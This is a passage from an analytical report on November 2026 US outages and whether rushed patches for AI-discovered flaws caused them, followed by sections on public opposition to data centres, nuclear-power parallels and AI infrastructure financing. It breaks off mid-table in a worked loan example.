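The table lists the incidents from *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues amid accelerated AI bug discovery* (Deutscher, 2026) and *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes for AI-found flaws* (Stanciuc, 2026), along with the explanations that companies and officials gave at the time or later. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs US air traffic control, and the National Security Agency (NSA) is the country's largest spy agency.

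| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft's Exchange Online email, for nearly a day | A Windows defect dating from July |
| 13 November | The FAA's communications network, which stopped departures nationwide for hours | Bad installation of a router in Arkansas |
| A few days later | United Airlines' applications for pilots, for 30 minutes | A technical issue |
| Week of 16 November | Services at Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase | Security patching, according to Bank of America's chief executive |
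| By 18 November | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | A technical issue |
| 17 November | NSANet, the NSA's internal classified network | Patching, according to the Director of National Intelligence; the NSA itself cited scheduled maintenance |

The Microsoft outage left 450 million people without email. Early reports attributed the outage to two bugs, one that had gone undetected for three months and another that appeared the day before. In its report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) instead described one defect and three ordinary conditions that exposed it. The defect made the servers that direct Exchange Online's traffic stop responding under heavy load. On 12 November, planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved onto the same servers, and North American use was at its peak.

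As servers stopped, the system automatically sent their traffic to working servers around the world, which had the same defect. This is the overload mechanism that Motter and Lai modelled. Price (2026) reports in *Microsoft reveals hidden bug behind global Outlook and Microsoft 365 outage* that more than 80% of the servers became unresponsive. Engineers then had to restart each affected server twice, once before applying the fix and once to activate it.

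The failure also affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the company's AI assistant. Most users could not open it, and most prompts failed. Its companion Copilot Cowork sometimes replied but could not read mail, files or calendars in Exchange Online. Teams and the file-sharing service SharePoint recovered sooner because their traffic was moved to other servers.

The FAA's trouble began on 21 October. NPR's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) gives the sequence from the testimony of the agency's head, Bryan Bedford:

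1. A technician from the contractor L3Harris tries to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, and fails.
2. On 13 November the technician tries again, unaware that the main fibre-optic line has a fault. The fault prevents the router from configuring itself properly.
3. The technician forces the change through. This sets off a cascade on the backup copper line, and a "firestorm" of signals floods the network.

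The FAA told Scribner (2026, *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop*) that connection attempts reached 1,000 every four to five seconds. Controllers at 17 of the 22 regional centres for high-altitude flights had intermittent trouble with radar and radio on both primary and backup lines. L3Harris stabilised the network by blocking traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. Cancellations that day eventually exceeded 12,000.

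The parties still disagree about the cause. Bedford blames a "bad installation", which *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (ABC News, 2026) describes as the preliminary root cause. L3Harris blames an incompatibility between two types of router. *FAA leader to face Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (Funk, 2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which made the new router, believes it worked as the installer had configured it. None of these explanations involves a security patch.

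### How faster discovery could cause outages

A patch is a software change that repairs a flaw. AI models can now search large amounts of code for flaws that an attacker could use. Attackers have similar tools, so an organisation that learns of a flaw has less time to repair it safely. Its staff install more patches at once and test each one less, and some patches break other software that relied on the old behaviour.

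Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America assigned 3,000 of its own staff and hired 1,000 contractors to repair flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed.

The risk of an outage rises with both the number of repairs and the haste with which staff make them. Suppose, for illustration, that each repair has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an outage. An organisation that makes 170 repairs in a month then has a 16% chance of at least one outage. With 1,400 repairs, the chance is 75%, even if staff test each repair as carefully as before. If haste doubles the risk of each repair, the chance rises to 94%. Few organisations use every Microsoft product, so most would make far fewer repairs, but more repairs and greater haste would still increase their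 risk.

Amit Shah, who runs the AI company InstaLILY, told Forlini that the person who approves a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch affects. This is an example of Perrow's interactive complexity. AI created this problem, but a second AI model might eventually help relieve it by tracing the affected systems and testing the patch.

### The evidence for the patching explanation

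Four sources support the explanation, from strongest to weakest:

1. Brian Moynihan, Bank of America's chief executive, said on the record that real-time AI security patching was causing the banks' glitches, as Betz (2026), in *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*, reports. He should know what happened at his own bank, though less about the others. He also has a reason to prefer this explanation, since customers may forgive a security improvement more readily than neglect.
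2. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, blamed patches for a flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites. Price and Claman (2026), in *Jay Clayton addresses concerns amid widespread tech outages*, report that he included the NSA outage in this. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, but the NSA's own account did not mention PHP.
3. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the NSA and bank outages. The senator's staff may have good information, but they did not run the systems.
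4. Three anonymous people told the *Washington Sun* that bank executives and the NSA had blamed the patches in private talks with members of Congress. This is second-hand, and readers cannot judge who the sources are.

These four confirmations may not all be independent. Warner's staff and the newspaper's sources could have heard the same briefing, and Moynihan could have been one of the executives who gave it.

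Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) judged the claim unproven on 18 November because it conflicted with explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA. Moynihan's statement six days later strengthens the case for the banks. The NSA's explanation may not conflict with Clayton's. EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026) reports that the agency described a temporary decline in performance during scheduled maintenance, which is when staff often install patches.

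Microsoft states that AI tooling did not cause the change behind its outage. This rules out a faulty change made by AI, but people may still have made the change to repair a flaw that AI had found. The executive summary does not give the purpose of the July change or of the maintenance that reduced capacity in November. If either was part of the extra security work, patching contributed to the Microsoft outage too, but nothing published shows that it did.

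### Testing the three explanations

The evidence for propagation, common cause and coincidence differs from incident to incident:

| Incident | Spread from an earlier outage? | Caused by AI-driven patching? | Best reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | No, it came first | No direct evidence | Separate fault |
| FAA | No, the trouble began with a failed installation in October | No, staff were replacing copper wire with fibre | Separate fault |
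| United | No evidence | No evidence | Unknown |
| Banks | No evidence | Yes, according to Moynihan and Warner's office | Common cause likely, at least at Bank of America |
| Apple | No evidence | No direct evidence | Unknown |
| NSA | No evidence | Yes, according to Clayton and Warner's office | Common cause plausible |

Propagation between organisations is the weakest explanation. Microsoft's email was down for nearly a day, and the banks and the NSA had problems the following week. Repairing Exchange Online did not restore the FAA's network, which recovered only when L3Harris blocked the two sites. Propagation was important within Microsoft and within the FAA, but nobody has shown that failures spread between the two.

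The outages may also have had a broader common cause. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that most of the organisations blamed failed system upgrades. Upgrades are so common, however, that they would be a frequent cause of outages in any week. They could explain the cluster only if organisations were making more of them than usual, or rushing them more, for a shared reason. AI-driven patching could be that reason at the banks, but the FAA was replacing old wiring under a separate programme.

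The evidence best supports a mixed explanation, in which patching contributed to the outages at some banks and perhaps at the NSA, and the Microsoft and FAA failures in the days before were a coincidence. Records of what each organisation changed in the 24 hours before its outage, and why, would test this directly.

### How surprising was the cluster?

John Herrman of *New York* magazine called the outages probably a "lumpy coincidence", as Mathis (2026), in *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?*, reports. Random events do form clusters. If independent events occur at an average of λ a week, the Poisson distribution gives the chance of exactly k in one week:

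P(k) = e^(−λ)λᵏ/k!

The average rate of major failures is difficult to estimate. Funk reports that the ground stop was the third nationwide one in 25 years, a rate of 0.12 a year. If the country has 220 comparable systems, which is a guess, and each fails at that rate, there would be about 26 major failures a year, or λ = 0.5 a week. The table in this section's chronology lists six incidents, counting the three banks as one.

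| What counts | Average per week | Incidents to explain | Chance in a given week | Chance of at least one such week in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major failures, with all six treated as major | 0.5 | 6 or more | 1 in 71,000 | 0.07% |
| Major failures, with only three treated as major | 0.5 | 3 or more | 1 in 70 | 53% |
| Major and smaller failures | 2 | 6 or more | 1 in 60 | 58% |

The first row makes coincidence look almost impossible because it compares a count that includes small incidents with an average of 0.5 that covers only major failures. United's problem lasted 30 minutes and affected fewer than 150 flights. In a quiet week it might have received little attention, but after the Microsoft and FAA failures, journalists had a reason to add it to a list. A fair comparison either leaves out the smaller incidents, as in the second row, or raises the average to include them, as in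 the third. With either correction, such a week is more likely than not to occur at some point in a year.

The result depends heavily on the assumed averages, and the model uses the same averages for every week. Even a very small probability would show only that failures were more frequent than the assumed rate or connected in some way, not that patching caused them. If patches explain the failures at the banks and the NSA, fewer failures remain to be attributed to chance. At an average of 0.5 major failures a week, two or more independent ones would occur in 9% of weeks, or nearly five weeks a year.

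### Testing and staged release

Staff usually protect against a bad patch with a staged release. They install it on a few machines, watch for problems and extend it to more only if none appear. If something breaks, they restore the earlier version before most users notice.

This works best for faults that appear quickly on a small scale, which Microsoft's defect did not. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*, it lay dormant from July until an unusual load exposed it, and newer servers were more vulnerable than those in the test laboratories. To find it, testers would have needed the same servers and settings as the live service, under at least as much load. A limit on automatic rerouting might also have kept the failure in one region, though with a worse outage there.

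Technicians had installed the same kind of router at least 68 times across the FAA's network without trouble, but such a record can be misleading. If one installation in 100 went wrong, 68 in a row would still succeed about half the time. After the ground stop, the FAA disabled the function that had flooded the network on about 60 similar routers. A limit on how many messages any one router could send would have contained this failure, even if nobody had predicted its cause.

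Staging updates takes time, and a known flaw stays open on each machine until the patch arrives. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance told Forlini that staff cannot always test every update fully, because there are so many and attackers can exploit flaws once they are known. A hospital could ease this tradeoff by quickly patching the machines that outsiders can reach and staging updates to the rest. It could also patch its main system and its fallback on different days, so that one bad patch doesn't disable both at once.

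Matishak (2026) reports in *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* that Markwayne Mullin, the Homeland Security secretary, wants companies to share more information about big patches before they take effect. Advance notice would let customers prepare and would help large companies avoid making risky changes at the same time. But attackers could also use it to work out where to look, so companies would have to limit who received the details.

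### Reactions among the public and in Congress

The outages prompted unproven theories about hacking, although the FBI's deputy director told a House committee on 18 November that investigators had no indication of malicious activity. iTnews reported that phishers, who send fraudulent messages to steal passwords or money, quickly exploited the Microsoft outage. The subheading of Mathis's article refers to a "panic-buying spree", a phrase that doesn't indicate how many people took part. Retail sales for the week could help show that.

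The clearest effect in Congress was a dispute over money. The administration had asked for $30 billion to modernise air traffic control days before the ground stop, and it raised the request to $50 billion afterwards. Lawmakers from both parties asked for a detailed breakdown, and some pointed out that the FAA had not yet spent billions from an earlier $12.5 billion. On 2 December, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy told Congress that his department must watch its contractors more closely, according to the Associated Press's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control system disruptions* (2026).

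Warner and other lawmakers focused on how quickly AI finds flaws, and Stanciuc mentions a new House bill on the same concern. These reactions show that a failure can affect AI politically even when its technical cause is uncertain, but they do not yet show a loss of compute supply. For the FAA, the failure led to a request for more investment, which would dampen cascading failures if the money went to making the network more robust.

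### Will the patching burden pass?

Steinhauer expects the work to rise to a peak and then fall as organisations repair the underlying flaws. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge, which disrupts traffic but prevents a collapse. Others expect outages to continue. *Trump Spy Chief Gives Chilling Warning About More Outages* (Francis, 2026) reports Clayton's warning on 22 November that "glitches, gaps, interruptions in service" were going to happen. Herrman calls the November cluster a probable coincidence but thinks outages will become routine.

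The disagreement is about how many flaws are old and how quickly programmers, or their AI agents, create new ones. In an invented example, a company's software contains 10,000 flaws. Each month AI finds a fifth of the remaining flaws and the company repairs them, starting with 2,000 in the first month. By the twelfth month, repairs fall to about 450 a month if new code adds 300 flaws a month, but only to about 1,540 if it adds 1,500.

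A more capable model could also find old flaws that its predecessors missed and start another peak. The age of the flaws in each monthly update would help settle the question. If most come from old code and the totals are falling, the bell curve is probably right. If a growing share comes from recent code, organisations would need permanently faster testing, because new flaws would keep adding to the backlog.

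## Opinion polls, local votes and planning decisions

Local opposition has stopped or delayed many planned data centres in the United States, so lost public acceptance is limiting some future compute supply. There is no sign that opposition has shut down computers already in use. A cascade through all four layers would also require AI failures to have turned people against data centres, and the evidence for that link is much weaker.

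### What people tell pollsters

AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research institute NORC, interviewed 2,140 US adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 8% thought it was developing too slowly, and a quarter thought the pace was about right. Among Democrats, 76% thought it was too fast, compared with 54% of Republicans. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points.

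Wording can change a poll's result considerably, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys with differently worded questions. All five used random samples and published their full wording. In each, more people were negative about AI than positive. The table shows three of them alongside the AP-NORC poll, with the questions shortened.

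| Pollster, 2026 | Question | Adults | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | Is AI developing too fast or too slowly? | 2,140 | 64% | 8% |
| Pew, June | Does growing use of AI make you more concerned or more excited? | 3,488 | 52% | 9% |
| Quinnipiac, March | Will AI do more harm or more good? | 1,397 | 55% | 34% |
| Ipsos, October | Is AI good or bad for society? | 2,545 | 57% | 42% |

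The share of positive answers depends heavily on whether there is a middle option. Pew let people answer that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Ipsos made people choose a side, and a far larger share answered positively. The negative share varies less, from 52% to 57% across Roser's three surveys.

Answers to questions about extreme risks vary even more. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the Ipsos poll, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction. Many people presumably think extinction is worth worrying about but not likely.

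Pew Research Center found that the share of American adults more concerned than excited about AI was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since.

Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) covers 32 countries and finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more excited about AI on average, while people in Europe and North America are more nervous. In Britain, 62% said that AI products made them nervous and 29% that they were excited, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. Across all 32 countries, an average of 50% said they were nervous. Most of the evidence below comes from the United States and may not apply in countries where people like AI more.

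### Why worried people keep using AI

Pew Research Center (2026) found that most US adults think AI is advancing too quickly, although about one in four use chatbots daily. *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) describes a similar contrast in a 37-country survey that Gallup conducted with Microsoft. The United States, Egypt and Palestine were the only countries where negative feelings about AI outweighed positive ones.

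Part of the contrast disappears once we separate frequent users from everyone else. Three-quarters of US adults do not use a chatbot every day, and much of the worry may come from them. Gallup found that frequent users generally trusted AI more and worried less, but could not tell whether use reduces worry or worry discourages use.

People also rate AI somewhat better for themselves than for society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports that in the October Ipsos poll, 50% thought AI was good for them personally and 42% thought it was good for society. Many people dislike AI on both counts and may use it anyway, for instance because an employer expects it.

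A further explanation is that giving up AI achieves little for the person who does it. A nurse who fears for her job gains nothing by refusing a chatbot that her colleagues use, and she loses its help. Voting against a data centre takes her almost no effort and might stop the project. If this is right, people who are worried about AI will oppose it in elections and planning meetings sooner than they will cancel subscriptions. Public opinion could then restrict the supply of compute while demand is still rising.

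### Votes and moratoria

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). Data centres lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). Mahoney says the results reflect anger over utility costs and pollution (*Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, 2026).

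The places that voted were not a random sample. A measure usually reaches the ballot because many residents already oppose a project, so the votes are better evidence of how strong opposition is where it exists than of how far it has spread. The count also depends on definitions. In September, *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) listed only 17 measures that had advanced in the 2026 election cycle. CNBC may have included smaller measures or ones that qualified later.

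Two large states had already acted. On 14 July, New York's governor paused state environmental permits for new hyperscale data centres, the largest kind, for up to a year. The pause is meant to protect electricity customers and the environment, according to the announcement reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) puts the affected development at $10 billion.

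On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered regulators and the grid operator ERCOT to audit every data centre that wanted to connect to the state's grid. Approvals had to stop in the meantime (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The order covers up to 300 projects, but ERCOT had already planned some of the audits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*). Policy analysts doubted that the audits would slow growth much, since the governor had released few details and the industry welcomed the audits.

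Texas may take stronger action on data centres. Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship in November, had called for a moratorium on them until the legislature could pass restrictions. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won a Senate seat, wants to end a sales tax exemption for data centres that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. Data Center Watch found limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centres consistently affects the result, so these victories do not show that the issue decided the election.

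Some local governments now act before anyone has proposed a project:

- Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data centre in a neighbouring city across the state line.
- Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached nearby communities.
- Independence County, Arkansas, banned data centres through 2031, citing its limited water supply.

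Superior and Harpersville were reacting to nearby projects rather than nearby bans, so these cases only partly resemble Watts's model, in which each place responds to what its neighbours do. The overload model of Motter and Lai is a closer parallel. If a ban in one county sends developers to the next, that county receives more proposals and has more reason to adopt its own ban. The dates of proposals and bans in neighbouring counties would show whether this is happening.

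### How many projects opposition has stopped

Data Center Watch keeps the most complete running count. It is a project of 10a Labs, an AI intelligence company that sells the detailed reports. Fortune (2026) gives the project's total for 2025, Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) gives the figure for the first quarter of 2026, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the figure for the second.

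| Period | US projects blocked or delayed | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

The numbers rose sharply and then fell, so they do not show steady acceleration. They also count projects that were delayed, perhaps by only a few months, together with projects that were blocked and may never provide any computing. Data Center Watch's first report, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, listed $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed over two years. If the same proportion held in the first half of 2026, opponents blocked about $56 billion of the $198 billion. Even that could be too high, because a project with setbacks in two quarters might be counted twice.

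The news outlet Heatmap counted only US projects cancelled because of local opposition, and found two in 2023, six in 2024 and 25 in 2025, according to Uptime Institute's *Data center cancellations on the rise as public opposition grows* (2026). Fortune reports more than 20 further cancellations in the first quarter of 2026.

Opposition does not always succeed. Residents of Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, and construction began weeks later. TechRadar's *59% of American oppose AI data centers being built in their community* reports that some developers have started to contest refusals and have won.

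In February, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that up to half of the world's data-centre projects due in 2026 could be late. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) lists power constraints, shortages of grid equipment and community opposition as causes. A data centre waiting for a transformer would open late even if nobody opposed it, so counts of delayed projects probably overstate the effect of opposition.

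### The share of planned capacity

Capacity is a better measure than money for estimating the effect on compute supply. The 25 projects cancelled in 2025 would have used at least 4.7 GW, or about 0.19 GW each. Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026) compares the total with a BloombergNEF forecast that US data centres will need 106 GW by 2035. The cancelled capacity equals 4.4% of that forecast.

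Adding the 20 projects from early 2026, and assuming the same average size, brings the total to roughly 8.5 GW, or 8% of the forecast. But the forecast includes data centres that already exist. Assuming they account for a third of it, the cancelled projects equal about 12% of the new capacity. Opposition had therefore cancelled very roughly a tenth of the new US capacity expected by 2035, before allowing for replacements.

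The true loss could well be smaller, because developers often consider several sites for one data centre, and cancelling one proposal may only delay the project. The loss could also be larger, since the estimate leaves out delays and sites where expected opposition kept developers from applying.

Data Center Watch's own figure is much higher. The projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter amounted to more than half of the large developments it began tracking then. But that figure includes delays, and a group that studies opposition may be more likely to hear about contested projects.

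Nobody has published a count of the cancelled capacity that developers rebuilt elsewhere. If they replaced half, the net loss in this estimate would be about 6% of new capacity. If they replaced nearly all of it, the main effect would be delay and extra cost. *Local opposition blocked $68 billion worth of data center projects* (Uko, 2026) reports that investment is still rising, so the industry as a whole can still find places to build. A researcher could measure replacement by checking whether each developer that lost a project obtained a similar amount of power at another site within two years.

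Delay alone has a limited effect on supply. Suppose developers normally add 10 GW a year, and opposition begins to delay half of each year's projects by one year. They add only 5 GW in the first year. From the second year, the projects delayed from the year before replace those newly delayed, so additions return to 10 GW. Capacity stays 5 GW below the original plan, and the gap widens only if the delays grow longer or affect more projects.

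### Electricity bills

Cost is the most common complaint about data centres, and it strongly affects support for them. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* cites a Politico poll in which 37% of respondents supported a new data centre in their area and 28% opposed it. Support fell to 23% if the data centre would add $5 a month to their energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50.

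Wholesale electricity costs in the PJM region, which includes northern Virginia, rose by 46% to $56.7 billion in the part of 2026 that PJM's independent market monitor had reviewed by August. The monitor attributed 9% of the total to data centres. Howland (2026) reports these figures in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*.

The 46% is the rise in total costs and the 9% is data centres' share of that total, so the two cannot be compared directly. Costs rose by about $17.9 billion in a year, from about $38.8 billion to $56.7 billion. Data centres' share was $5.1 billion. Even if all of that were new, it would equal only 29% of the rise. On this reading, most of the increase had other causes.

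But a customer can raise total costs by more than it pays, because its demand can raise the price for everyone. In an invented example, existing customers buy 100 units of electricity at $50 each, for $5,000. New data centres buy another 5 units, which more expensive power stations have to supply, and the price for everyone rises to $60. The data centres pay $300 of the new $6,300 total, or 4.8%, but they caused the whole $1,300 increase. The 29% is therefore an upper limit only if the monitor's 9% includes what data centres add to other customers' costs.

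Wholesale costs are also only part of a household bill, which includes the cost of local wires. Residents are right that data centres can raise bills, but the figures do not support blaming data centres for the whole 46%. The political effect depends on what people believe, and households whose bills have just gone up have little reason to work out how much of the increase data centres caused.

### Water, noise, jobs and distrust

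In its first report, Data Center Watch found that opposition was largely about local concerns. Besides bills, residents mentioned water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space. TechSpot notes that developers who cannot get enough power from the grid may build their own gas-fired generators, which neighbours also oppose.

Distrust of developers and officials makes these complaints worse. Data Center Watch reports growing demands for disclosure after developers and local officials signed nondisclosure agreements about projects. In Texas, the organiser Matthew Rodriguez told Ruddock that rural voters saw the same officials closing schools and "giving billions to data centers". Quieter cooling would not resolve that complaint, which is about who pays for the projects and who makes decisions about them.

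Job losses are a different kind of grievance, because people who fear them expect AI to work well rather than fail. In the October Ipsos poll, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs. This fear is a reason to oppose AI everywhere, even if the local data centre is silent and pays for its own electricity. In the Politico poll, however, only 21% chose job losses as their greatest concern, compared with 29% for higher electricity costs and 24% for blackouts.

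### Construction or failures of AI?

Most of the opposition seems to come from the construction and running of data centres. Both the reasons people give and the timing support this. Between 2023 and 2025, general concern about AI stayed flat in Pew's surveys, but construction increased and cancellations of data centres rose from two a year to 25.

None of the moratoria described above was a response to an AI system that failed, and the best-known failures came too late to explain the backlash. New York's moratorium came eight days before data centres dropped off the Virginia grid and seven weeks before ChatGPT, Claude and Grok failed together. The ballot votes came nine days before Microsoft's email outage, the first of the November failures. The Texas order came twelve days after the Virginia event, but ERCOT had already been planning audits.

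Some evidence suggests that opposition to data centres is not only local. About two-thirds of Americans in the Ipsos poll opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and local noise cannot explain objections to distant projects. A petition against one project in Tennessee gathered more than 500,000 signatures online, many presumably from people who live nowhere near it. National opposition could reflect electricity prices, dislike of technology companies or fear of AI itself. Embarrassing failures may have added to that fear over the years, even if no single failure had a noticeable effect.

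A survey experiment could separate these motives. Researchers would describe the same building, with the same power and water use, to two randomly chosen groups, telling one that it was for AI and the other that it was for storing films and email. The difference in support would measure the effect of AI's reputation. Repeating the experiment after a widely reported failure would show how much the failure changed that effect.

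Social licence theory ties public support to a developer's local behaviour, so it cannot explain bans in places that no developer has approached. News from elsewhere must have influenced those places, as social amplification predicts, but that news was about data centres, not the wrong answers or outages of AI systems.

The observed feedback loop is therefore shorter than the ring of four layers. Construction provokes opposition, which restricts further construction. The loop slows growth and does not amplify failures, because people have less to oppose when fewer sites are built. It could still make a compute shortage harder to end, because a provider that lost a large data centre might need to replace it quickly and would have to apply for permits in places that had become hostile to data centres.

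### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island and Fukushima

US orders for nuclear reactors collapsed before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, falling from about 40 in 1973 to two in 1978. Electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and construction costs had soared. The accident harmed the industry further, and nuclear power is the usual example of a technology that lost public acceptance after an accident.

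The number of working reactors in the United States kept rising after the accident, from about 70 in 1979 to more than 110 in 1990, because utilities finished many they had already begun. Public opposition and stricter rules made those projects slower and more expensive, and help explain why new orders did not recover. But cheap fossil fuels and weak demand would have discouraged orders anyway.

The Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, New York, shows how losing public acceptance can stop a completed plant. After the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, federal regulators required emergency plans for the area around each reactor, which gave local governments a way to obstruct a plant by refusing to take part in the planning. Suffolk County refused in 1983, after concluding that Long Island could not be evacuated safely. The utility finished the plant, at a cost of about $6 billion,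 but agreed in 1989 to close it before it had entered commercial service.

Acceptance had a larger effect after the Fukushima accident of 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns at three Japanese reactors. Japan had 54 reactors before the accident and ran none for nearly two years from September 2013. By the end of 2025, operators had restarted 14. New safety standards, lawsuits and the need for local consent all slowed the restarts, and some owners scrapped old reactors because upgrades would have cost too much.

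Governments elsewhere reacted differently to the same accident. Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power and had recently extended the deadlines. It closed eight of its 17 reactors within months of the accident and the last three in 2023. China paused approvals of new reactors until 2012 and has since built more than any other country. Each country's response depended on earlier politics and on how much its government wanted the electricity.

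These cases show that a failure can reduce supply through public opinion, and that it can close existing plants as well as block new ones. They also suggest two reasons why the link may be weaker for AI. First, a reactor meltdown endangers the people who live nearby, which gives them a reason to oppose the next reactor, whereas an AI model's wrong answer in a hospital doesn't endanger people who live near the data centre that ran it. Second, data centre developers can move to another site more easily, because a data centre typically takes 12 to 18 months to build and can serve customers far away. A closer parallel to Three Mile Island would be an accident at a data centre, such as a battery fire that forced a town to evacuate.

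## Financial accounts and stress scenarios

Developers pay for data centres years before customers pay for the computing. They borrow against the revenue they expect from hospitals, banks and other organisations. If those organisations adopt AI slowly, or a planning board blocks a site, developers have less money for the next data centre. Lower revenue expectations today can therefore reduce the compute available in 2028, even if every existing machine keeps running.

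### Spending ahead of revenue

The biggest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud services. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) puts planned capital spending for 2026 at about $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta.

Until recently, companies like these could pay for AI out of their profits. But in 2025, AI companies' investment outgrew the cash they generated, according to the July edition of the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026). The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, has since turned negative at Alphabet and Meta.

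Borrowing fills much of the gap. Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports the Bank of England's November estimate that hyperscalers will issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, over twice as much as in 2025. Some of the other debt belongs to special purpose vehicles, separate companies that each own a project such as a data centre. A hyperscaler signs a long lease or guarantees the loan, but the debt may not appear in its accounts.

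The Bank of England estimates the hyperscalers' total exposure at just over $4 trillion. According to EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026), this includes debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities. The figure is a total of obligations, not a forecast of losses, and many of the commitments will buy equipment that the companies can use.

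Much of the expected revenue comes from a few AI developers. In January 2026, Microsoft told investors that OpenAI accounted for about 45%, or about $280 billion, of the $625 billion in commercial revenue it had under contract but had not yet earned. The Bank of England's *All chips in!* points out that chip makers, cloud providers, model developers and data-centre operators all derive their expected earnings from future AI use. A single disappointing forecast could therefore hit them all at once.

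### A circular deal

In circular financing, a supplier invests in a customer, which uses money from its investors to buy the supplier's products. In November 2025, Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic announced a deal of this kind:

1. Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion.
2. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, Azure.
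3. Azure would provide the computing on Nvidia chips, so some of Anthropic's payments would help Microsoft to buy from Nvidia.

The two suppliers could thus provide up to half the money for Anthropic's purchase. The purchase is still a real exchange, because Anthropic receives computing and the suppliers receive shares. But the deal is sound only if Anthropic's customers or other investors supply the rest. Otherwise, Microsoft would lose revenue, Nvidia could lose orders, and both companies' shares in Anthropic would fall in value. Anthropic raised about $81 billion from the public in November 2026, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), so it now depends less on its suppliers' money.

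The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reviewed 14 circular deals made since 2023. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) puts the totals at about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for $1.4 trillion of future revenue commitments. Even if all of that financing went towards the commitments, $450 billion would have to come from elsewhere, and the borrowers would still have to repay the debt.

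If a company that received such investment ran into trouble, its suppliers would expect less revenue, their stakes in it would lose value, and the debt behind the deals would become riskier. Stan (2026) reports in *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction* that Wu has warned of a "triple whammy" from these arrangements.

### How a weaker forecast cancels a project

A common loan condition requires a project's yearly cash, after running costs, to exceed its loan payments by a set margin. In an invented example, a developer plans a $1 billion data centre and arranges to borrow $800 million of the cost. The lender will release each instalment only if forecast cash is at least 1.25 times the loan payments. Then hospitals and other customers reduce their plans for AI, and the revenue forecast falls by 10%.

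| Per year | Original forecast | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $190 million | $171 million |
| Running costs | $50 million | $50 million |
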